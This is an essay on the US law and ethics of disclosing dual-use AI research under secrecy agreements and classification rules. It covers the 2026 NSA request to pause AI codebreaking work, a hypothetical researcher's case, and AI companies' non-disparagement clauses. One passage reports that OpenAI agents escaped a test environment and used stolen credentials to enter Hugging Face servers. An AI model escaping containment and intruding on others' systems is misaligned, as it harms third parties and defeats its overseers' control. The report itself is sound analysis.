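# Disclosing dual-use AI research against a secrecy agreement: the law, the ethics and the cases

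## What is being disclosed, and what forbids it

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. The older examples come from biology, where an experiment that helps vaccine makers may also help someone build a weapon. In artificial intelligence, a newer source of examples, a model that finds flaws in encryption can help engineers replace the weak parts but can also help thieves and spies read encrypted data.

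People who make dual-use AI discoveries usually work for a company, sometimes for a government, and have usually promised not to reveal what they learn there. A researcher may come to think that outsiders need to know about a danger but that her promise forbids her to tell them. Whether she may speak anyway depends on what she would reveal, which promise or law binds her, and whom she would tell. American law matters most because most of the leading AI companies and most of the disputes are American.

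### What counts as dual-use

The United States Government (2024), in a policy on risky biology, defined dual-use research as legitimate research whose products people can use for "benevolent or harmful purposes". This is broad enough to include most work on faster computer chips. The policy therefore marked out a smaller class, "dual use research of concern", which it defined as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to produce something a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The definition's two tests, how much work remains for the wrongdoer and how large the harm would be, also make sense outside biology. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts how the concept began with the fear of biological warfare and has since spread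 to AI.

The legal rules have not spread with it. The White House replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) still covers only the life sciences, and it excludes purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Neither policy covers a discovery about encryption.

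Such a discovery became public in December 2026. The US government mentioned it in an announcement on December 2. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but they told everyone to move to newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics. Defenders could do this without learning how the attack works, though they had to trust the companies' claim that it works.

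### Four things a researcher might reveal

A method is the technical detail that would let someone else reproduce a dangerous result. Publishing one lets other experts check it and helps defenders study the flaw, but it also gives attackers the same information. Computer-security researchers have argued for decades over how to handle this. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes two camps. Advocates of full disclosure publish a flaw openly to force the people responsible to act, while advocates of responsible disclosure tell the affected company privately, allow time for a repair and publish later. Responsible disclosure works well when one company can issue one repair, but less well when the weakness is in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme. That kind of weakness can't be patched, so every organisation that uses the scheme has to move to another one.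 Anthropic and OpenAI had planned their own move for several years out before they brought it forward to the first half of 2027. A method published early in a wait of several years stays useful to attackers for most of that time.

A test result shows what a model can do without showing how. For example, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An attacker cannot learn the method from that statement, but a rival laboratory can learn that the search is worth the money, so revealing even a bare result has some downside.

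How much a researcher can publish while holding back the method varies from case to case. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can influence which sources AI search engines cite, reports its measurements but withholds the templates and tools that would make manipulation easier. The paper argues that firms already sell such manipulation, that the measurements help defenders more than manipulators, and that without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The first reason is strong where it applies, but it does not apply when the researcher may be the only person who knows the method.

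A disclosure may concern an incident that has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and, using stolen login details, entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information their task required (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The first argument for disclosing such an incident is that the victim needs to know how the intruders got in, and its customers may need to change their passwords. Outsiders also learn how a model behaved in the world, which they could only infer from laboratory tests. But a full account of a break-in may give others a method for repeating it, at least until someone fixes the vulnerability.

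A claim of misconduct by the employer is about what people did, such as managers hiding a test result or breaking a safety promise. An outsider can often judge such a claim with very little technical detail, so the risk of helping an attacker is small. But the claim could harm accused people who may have done nothing wrong, which is a reason to take it first to someone with the power to investigate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowers are valuable in AI because trade secrecy hides so much from outsiders. The misconduct they report need not be a crime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any existing law.

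Real documents mix all of these. An internal report on an escaped model might describe the escape, state what the model can do, include the code it used and show that a manager ignored two warnings. Someone who leaks the whole report to prove that the manager ignored the warnings also publishes the code.

### Where the duty of silence comes from

Government classification imposes the strictest duty of secrecy. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out the American classification system, only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can initially classify information, so a company cannot do so on its own authority. The government must own or control the information, or have had someone produce it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as cryptology, and the official must expect its release to damage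 national security.

People who receive access to classified information sign the United States Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (SF 312). They agree never to share classified information with anyone without first verifying that the government has authorised that person to receive it, or getting written permission. The agreement covers classified information even when it is unmarked or spoken, and it lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. A signer who breaches it can lose their clearance and job, and can be prosecuted. The agreement preserves existing rights to report to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies. Private employees sign it too, because federal regulations in the eCFR allow agencies to require it of contractors, licensees and grantees with access to national security information.

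An employee's duty of secrecy usually comes from a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, that she signed. Most of these agreements cover far more than dangerous research. If she breaks hers, the employer can dismiss or sue her, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. Some employees have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even using information that is already public.

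Trade-secret law can apply even without a signed agreement. It protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a method for breaking encryption could easily qualify. Violations can carry criminal penalties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. That is very different from telling a regulator about a danger, but it is a reason not to assume that only government secrets can lead to prison.

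People often call a company's secrets "classified", which can lead a frightened employee to overestimate or underestimate the legal risk of disclosing them. "Confidential" is more confusing still, because companies stamp it on ordinary memos and the government uses it for the lowest of its three classification levels, below Secret and Top Secret. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused three safety researchers of mishandling "sensitive information" when it fired them in the autumn of 2026. That was the company's own category, and the penalty was dismissal. If the government had classified the same material, sharing it with someone unauthorised to receive it could have been an offence under the espionage laws.

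The limits on government and company secrecy also differ. The Obama administration barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and told people with authorised access to challenge markings they think improper. A company can keep a memo secret because it is embarrassing, subject to any limits in whistleblower statutes. *AI Security Priorities* notes that AI companies increasingly handle classified information when they work with government agencies. A researcher may therefore be subject to both regimes, and could lose her job for disclosing some files and go to prison for disclosing others.

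### Who hears it

Telling a manager or the board of directors normally breaks no promise, since the information stays inside the company. The board matters when the managers are the problem. A regulator or legislator is outside the company, may have power to demand documents, and can keep a method out of public view. The law protects only some of these reports. Managers, boards, inspectors general and regulators can all be approved channels, meaning that the law or the employer allows a person to bring concerns to them. For classified information, the list is much shorter and excludes officials without the right clearance.

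An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a company lets examine its models or incidents. Its position is less settled, because the company both invites it in and decides what it may see. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no specific reasons in public, according to Forlini, and did not link the firings to METR. It is unclear from the public record who is right, but an employee who deals with an evaluator every day would be wise to get written limits on what they may share.

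Public disclosure means releasing information to the press, online or in a publication, outside any approved channel. It reaches people who can pressure a company that has ignored every private complaint, but it also reaches attackers and cannot be undone. Leaked classified information is not automatically declassified, so the duty to keep it secret continues.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and only 13% reported anonymously. They tended to turn to more independent, external recipients over time. Speaking up harmed the careers of between 43% and 57% of them. These cases all became known well enough to study, which probably excludes employees who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and went back to work. The figures may therefore make reporting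 internally look more hopeless than it is.

### The case of Judith

An invented researcher makes the disagreements easier to see. Call her Judith. Her facts are these:

1. Judith tests models at an American AI company. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. She has no security clearance and has never signed SF 312, and the government neither paid for her work nor controls it.
2. She finds that an unreleased model can forge a common type of digital signature, the safeguard that lets phones and laptops tell a genuine software update from a fake. Each forgery takes the model two days and about $40,000 of computing.
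3. She has repeated the result three times on test keys that she made herself, and a colleague has checked it. Nobody has attacked a real device, and she has no sign that anyone outside the company knows of the weakness.
4. A safer type of signature exists. Device makers would need about a year to switch to it.
5. She holds two documents. One contains the method, including working code. The other is a single page that gives the test result and the cost, with nothing on how the model did it.
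6. Her managers have told her to discuss the finding with nobody outside her team of six. They plan to release the model in ten weeks, with a filter to block such requests, and they argue that any public hint would set attackers looking. Judith expects the filter to fail but has not shown that it will.
7. The company's published safety policy promises to report findings of this kind to the government before a release. The managers have made no report and do not intend to. Judith knows of no statute that requires one.

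Judith has a method, a test result and a possible case of misconduct, but no incident to report. Small changes to these facts would matter a good deal. If a forged update had already reached people's phones, there would be victims to tell. If no safer signature existed, device makers could do little with a warning. If her managers had gone promptly to the government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, she would have much less reason to bypass them.

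The legal position would change most if the government placed its own restrictions on the work. The main American companies paused their AI codebreaking research in 2026 at the NSA's request, and the agency is considering whether to require security clearances for it, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. If it did, someone in Judith's job might have a duty of secrecy to the government as well as to her employer.

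People hold three main views on cases like Judith's. The first is that she should keep her agreement and raise her concern only through approved channels. The second is that she should publish the research, including the method, because defenders and other scientists need all of it. The third is that she may break secrecy only to give a warning, with enough evidence for people to believe it, and must keep the method to herself.

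## How AI research can become a government secret

Judith's company funded her work itself, without a government contract. No American law lets an official simply declare such private research secret, except possibly when it concerns nuclear weapons. Several narrower laws apply only when something triggers them, such as public money, a patent application, an export or a signature on a form. Much of the confusion over AI codebreaking in late 2026 arose because people didn't know which of these laws, if any, the NSA was relying on.

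### Classification

The main rules for classifying information are in the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526, which no later order appears to have replaced. The most important rule for a company researcher is that information can be classified only if it is owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. Work done under a government contract easily meets this test, but work that a company did for itself normally doesn't.

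"Control" is the vaguest of these words. The order defines it as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. Read literally, that excludes anything an agency did not originate. But once a company reports a finding to the NSA, the agency has its own file on the finding and can certainly classify its own assessment of which systems are vulnerable. An employee who reads the agency's reply may then hold classified information, even though the original finding is not classified.

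The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose information-security manual is more explicit. The department may not classify something that a company or individual developed independently, without access to related classified information, unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it or the contractor asks to put it under the classification system. President Carter's 1978 order on classification contained a similar protection for private research generally. The 2009 order does not, so the protection now depends on a manual that the department could rewrite. Under the manual's exceptions, an AI company could also sell the government an interest in a finding, or volunteer it for classification while keeping ownership, without the consent of the researcher who made the discovery.

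The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This protects most mathematics, but it gives weak protection to codebreaking research, which is clearly related to national security. The ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment would stop an official whose only reason was to hide an agency's mistake, but probably not one who also had a genuine security reason. Someone who challenges a classification can appeal to a panel of agencies, but has to keep the information secret in the meantime. Courts rarely overrule the executive on whether a release would do harm.

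Scientists often point to another limit, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985 after some officials had sought to restrict unclassified university research. Under the directive, if national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify it. Otherwise the agency may impose only the restrictions that statutes already provide. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive. But it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and expressly contrasts this with proprietary research. A university mathematician with a federal grant can therefore rely on it, but Judith can't, because her work has no federal funding and isn't intended for publication. The directive is also only a presidential instruction to agencies, which a later president can withdraw.

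Classification can also reach a company's work indirectly, through the tests it runs. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds for evaluating these models are classified. The framework containing them is not classified, but the administration had still not published it in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Under the ordinary rules, anyone who restates or builds on classified information has to carry the classification over to the new document. A company's score for its own model on a classified test could therefore become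 secret if the score would reveal what the test measures.

### Nuclear data, patents and exports

The rules are stricter for nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. People call such data "born secret" because the government interprets the law to mean that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it, whoever that person is and whoever funded the work. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional when applied to private people. In 1979 the government relied on it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case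 before an appeals court decided it.

An AI researcher could run into this rule even outside a weapons laboratory. If she tests whether a model can correct errors in a nuclear bomb design, and it can, the transcript may contain Restricted Data. The definition of Restricted Data does not cover codebreaking, and Congress has never passed a "born secret" law for cryptography.

Patent secrecy orders can also cover privately funded research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency says it is needed. Thousands are in force at any time. The owner can seek compensation. Anyone who knows of the order and deliberately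 discloses the invention without permission risks up to two years in prison. An order on an application from Judith's company would therefore bind Judith too once she knew about it.

But the company has to apply for a patent first. A mathematical discovery is not patentable, though a machine or process that uses it may be. A company with a way to forge signatures is more likely to keep it as a trade secret.

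Export controls depend on who receives the information. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and their control list includes tools for defeating encryption. Working attack code is more likely to fall on the list than a theorem about numbers. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in a California office counts as an export to that colleague's country, known as a deemed export, and may need a licence. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

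The regulations exempt information that is already published, and they exempt fundamental research, meaning research that the people doing it intend to publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The second exemption mostly helps universities. A company that orders its staff to say nothing has given it up. A research group that accepts government review as the price of continuing its work may also lose it, at least until the reviewers clear the results. The exemption for published information produces an odd result: posting a technical paper for the whole world can be lawful under the export rules when emailing the same material to one person abroad is not. (Encryption software has some additional rules, so this doesn't hold for every kind of code.)

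Nationality restrictions can severely affect AI companies, which hire from many countries. In 2026 the Trump administration briefly barred foreigners, including some of the model's inventors, from accessing Anthropic's Mythos model, then lifted the ban (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### What a signature adds

All of these laws apply even to people who have made no promise to the government. Signing SF 312 adds a contract with a lifelong duty of secrecy, which extends even to information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. The signer accepts that the classified information she is given access to belongs to the government or is under its control. She also agrees that a court may order her not to publish, and she signs over any money she makes from an unauthorised disclosure to the government.

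SF 312 requires signers who are unsure whether something is classified to ask before disclosing it, but it does not by itself require them to submit everything they write. Full prepublication review comes with other agreements, mainly Form 4414, which covers "sensitive compartmented information", the category for intelligence sources and methods. People who sign Form 4414 must submit any writing, including fiction, that contains such information or describes activities related to it, and the government has up to 30 working days to respond. Codebreaking for the NSA usually involves such information, so a researcher who took a clearance for that work would probably sign both forms. Form 4414 would restrict her publishing far more than SF 312.

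*Snepp v. United States* (1980) shows that skipping the review can be expensive. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval, but he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, without hearing oral argument. It held that he had breached a position of trust and imposed a constructive trust on his earnings, which gave all the profits to the government. Three justices dissented, partly because the government had not shown that he leaked any secret.

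Courts still enforce the rule. The government sued Edward Snowden, a former CIA employee and NSA contractor, over a 2019 memoir he had not submitted for review, and won a judgment for more than $5 million. In 2021 a federal appeal court rejected a challenge by former officials to the whole review system. Snepp and Snowden had both signed agreements with intelligence agencies, so neither case supports taking a book's earnings from someone like Judith, who has signed only an employer's confidentiality agreement.

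### The criminal law

The two most important offences in the US criminal code can apply to people who never signed a secrecy agreement. Section 793 of Title 18, which began as part of the Espionage Act of 1917, makes it a crime to wilfully pass "information relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. If the information is not in a document, prosecutors must also prove that the accused had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. They do not have to prove that she wanted either result, and the statute has no public-interest defence. Keeping a document without authority can also be an offence. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

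Section 793 predates the classification system and does not mention it, so in theory it could cover a company's unclassified research. Courts have narrowed it to information that the government holds closely. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry compiled from magazines, letters and conversations with factory workers. The armed services had never thought it necessary to withhold that information, and the judges would not treat it as secret. The case is a good precedent for someone who discloses a private company's research, but a weaker one if the NSA had already asked the company to keep that research quiet.

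Congress added Section 798 in 1951. It forbids anyone to knowingly and wilfully disclose or publish classified information about the codes, cryptographic systems or cryptographic devices used by the United States or any foreign government, or about communications intelligence (intercepting and reading messages). The maximum sentence is again ten years. Prosecutors do not need to show that the person had reason to expect harm, and because the offence expressly includes publishing, it can apply to a journalist or blogger as well as the person who leaked the information.

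Two definitions in section 798 could matter for AI research. The statute defines classified information as whatever a US agency has "specifically designated" for restricted distribution for reasons of national security. It doesn't require the government to own the information, so a prosecutor could argue that an NSA designation was enough even for private research. A court might well answer that an agency cannot designate what the executive order gives it no power to classify, but the question appears untested. The statute also defines a cryptographic system as a way of disguising or concealing the meaning of communications. Judith's signatures prove who sent a software update and don't conceal anything, so her lawyer could argue that they fall outside this definition. That argument would be unreliable, because governments use signature devices too and the clause on devices is worded differently.

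The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop publication in advance. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War. The amendment gives much less protection against prosecution afterwards, especially to someone who had authorised access to the information.

### The codebreaking pause of 2026

VandeHei traces the episode to private conversations over the summer of 2026 between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies. The companies reported their progress to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates models. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it. The administration asked the companies to pause.

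Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of two anonymous sources in a December 6 Reuters report, which Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' sources also said that Google's cryptography research almost stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

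The companies still published some work on cryptography. On November 30 Anthropic released four theoretical papers on a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind the newer encryption standards. The Financial Times reported that unpublished results had alarmed the government, not these papers, as many people had assumed. Citing two people familiar with the unpublished results, it also reported that they did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, online banking and email.

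On December 2 the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office urged organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Castro (2026) notes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the next day.

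Also on December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. Two days later the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses, without giving the methods. Anthropic's text of their joint statement does not mention a pause, but in it the companies endorse a remark by Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the Times report is right, the endorsement seems to be a fairly pointed criticism of the NSA's request.

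Reuters and Axios both published fuller accounts on December 6, but they differ on which companies paused. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. In Axios, VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters gave more detail, including a separate month for Google and for Anthropic. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because The Information had described Chen's instruction before Reuters reported the pause. The evidence for Google is weaker because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, nobody had reported its pause before Reuters did. OpenAI and Anthropic very probably restricted this work, and Google reportedly did, but the extent of each pause is unknown.

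Accounts of the NSA's role also differ. On December 8, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described a directive to the three companies that would also cut academic researchers off from AI tools for encryption research. The same day, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). The companies could be under an order, a request, or an arrangement that the agency would describe as neither.

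The NSA's proposals go further than a pause. According to a Reuters report on Geo News, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking finding, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The agency had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

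The government can make a request without special legal authority, and a company is free to agree. A binding rule would need such authority, and existing laws are a poor fit. The executive order gives the NSA no obvious power over research that the government neither owns nor controls. No one has reported that a patent application is involved, and the "born secret" rule covers only nuclear data. Export controls come closest. The Commerce Department could require licences before foreign staff see certain code or companies send it abroad, but this would only restrict who receives the work, and Americans could continue it. Congress could pass a new statute, which would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

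A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but if the mathematics stays unclassified, SF 312 gives the government little control over it. A clearance rule therefore makes most sense if the NSA also expects to classify the results or bring the work under contract.

The government has other ways to get agreement. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. VandeHei reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" pause. Some executives may also agree with the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,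 said that deciding "who sees what when" in codebreaking research was rightly up to the government.

Critics doubt that secrecy would work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, adds that researchers barred from looking for weaknesses cannot warn anyone about them. These are good arguments against a long ban but weaker ones against a short pause while defenders begin to respond, since even a rival 90 days behind would need those 90 days to catch up.

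### Which rules would bind Judith

In the first scenario, the NSA asks Judith's company to pause and the company agrees, with no further legal step. Judith would then owe the government no secrecy, because the request went to her employer and she has signed nothing with the government. The company can still tell her to stop work and keep quiet, and it can dismiss her or sue her under the confidentiality agreement if she refuses. Section 798 would very probably not apply, because a request to stop research does not designate any information as secret. Disclosure would carry a small risk under section 793, because the request is some evidence that the government wanted the information withheld. That risk is much higher for the code than for the single page, which a reader could not use to forge anything. Sending the code privately to a foreign expert could also break the export rules.

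Now suppose the company has Judith get a security clearance so that the research can restart, and she signs SF 312 and Form 4414. Signing does not make her original finding classified. But anything she learns from the NSA may be classified, including whether the agency already knew of the weakness and which government systems depend on it. If she wants to publish her single page, she will probably have to submit it for review, because its subject is closely related to her current work for the agency. If she publishes without review, she could lose her clearance and any money she earns from the page, even if a court later finds that it contains no secrets.

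The clearance would also weaken her best defence. The Defense Department's manual protects work done without access to related classified information. Judith's first three tests qualify, but a fourth test run after an NSA briefing might not, and a year later it could be hard to show which of her ideas came before the briefing. A researcher in this position would do well to make a dated record of what she knew before she signed and leave it with the company's lawyers, since keeping a copy at home might create another problem.

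Finally, suppose that officials classify the finding. They would need a basis for it, most likely a contract or the company's own request. If they had one, the fact that Judith had never signed anything would make little difference to her criminal liability. Once she knew of the classification, giving the code to a journalist could be an offence under section 793, and probably under section 798 too if the courts count signatures as cryptography. Keeping copies at home could be a further offence. The government could not, however, claim her earnings under SF 312. If she were not an American citizen, she would normally be ineligible for a clearance and might lose lawful access to her own discovery. One of Reuters' sources described this prospect for some foreign cryptographers.

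The single page could be classified too, because officials can classify the mere fact that an attack exists as well as how it works. The executive order requires them to mark which portions of a document are classified, so they could choose to keep Judith's code secret and leave her warning free to publish.

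## What AI companies' confidentiality agreements forbid

Unless the government gets involved, the only promise binding Judith is the one she made to her employer. Most AI researchers sign an employment agreement when they join, and some companies ask them to sign another when they leave. The wording varies, but many of these agreements contain the same few clauses. An employee who reads those clauses as a general ban on talking will keep quiet about things she is free to say.

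### The usual clauses

The confidentiality clause is the broadest. It typically covers any non-public information an employee learns through her job, such as test results, research plans and internal arguments, even if nobody has marked it secret. It usually continues after she leaves. She may still discuss what the company has published, use her general skills elsewhere and give opinions based on public facts. She has to be careful when discussing leaks, because confirming a rumour can reveal confidential information.

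The company can dismiss her for a breach and, if it finds out in time, ask a court for an injunction ordering her not to publish. It can also sue for damages, but it has to prove a loss, which is difficult when the disclosure embarrassed the company but lost it no customers. The First Amendment gives her little protection. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that printed his name after promising to keep it secret.

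Trade-secret law adds heavier penalties. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can recover its losses and any gains the defendant made, and a court can award up to twice that sum on top if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously. The company can also refer the matter to prosecutors as theft, which carries up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the accused intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner. That describes an engineer who takes code to a rival much better than a researcher who warns the public without payment.

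An assignment-of-inventions clause gives the employer ownership of what an employee invents for her job. California exempts things she makes entirely in her own time with her own equipment, unless they relate to the employer's business, so a researcher who finds an AI attack at home over a weekend might not own it. The clause stops her from patenting her work, selling it or giving it away, but not from talking about it. If she posts code she wrote for the company, the company can sue for copyright infringement. Copyright doesn't cover a mathematical fact, though the confidentiality clause may still forbid her to reveal one.

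A non-disparagement clause can forbid even true criticism, depending on its wording. Some clauses cover only malicious or false statements, while others cover anything that could harm the company's reputation. Criticizing the whole industry is usually safer than criticizing one firm. Companies sometimes enforce these clauses. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an emergency arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, to stop promoting her memoir *Careless People*, because her severance agreement contained such a clause. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was accurate, and the order did not bind the publisher, which kept selling it.

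Most agreements also require an employee to return or delete company documents when she leaves. The confidentiality clause still governs what she does with information she remembers. Even a whistleblower can be liable for taking files. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from a General Dynamics subsidiary that she accused of defrauding the US government, and in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the company's contract claim against her. The judges left open whether public policy might protect a whistleblower who took only what she reasonably needed, but they found Cafasso's copying far too indiscriminate to qualify.

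A forfeiture clause makes speaking expensive without forbidding it. AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which employees earn, or "vest", over several years. The clause lets the company cancel or take back an employee's equity if she breaks another promise or refuses to sign a new one. The company would have to sue its former employee to get damages, but if it cancels her shares, it can wait for her to sue.

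### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined several of these clauses in the papers it gave to departing staff. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, people who signed could never criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. This appears to have been common in OpenAI's departure agreements since 2017.

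Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth, a loss that news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

Kokotajlo pointed out that even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. He could announce, as he did that June, that he had lost confidence in the company to behave responsibly, but supporting this with an unpublished test result would have broken those terms.

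On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreements in Vox, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

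It is unclear how long that exception lasted. A letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) refers to OpenAI's July statement that it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees, and the letter mentions no exception. AIWI counts only five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while an outside researcher estimated that more than 500 may have signed. The low count doesn't show that the others are still bound, since people who were released have no need to say so publicly.

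Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had begun removing the terms, would not enforce existing ones and would let people say they had signed them. OpenAI and Anthropic made these changes voluntarily, so other companies could still use the clauses they dropped.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a non-disparagement clause in its employment contract, so many of its London researchers had to accept it to get the job. The clause barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Few outsiders noticed it until Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 and published the contract terms. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest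 of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

Liguori spoke despite the clause, and told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that being sued by a company of its size was a different kind of risk. A second DeepMind researcher resigned that month over military work, and the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*.

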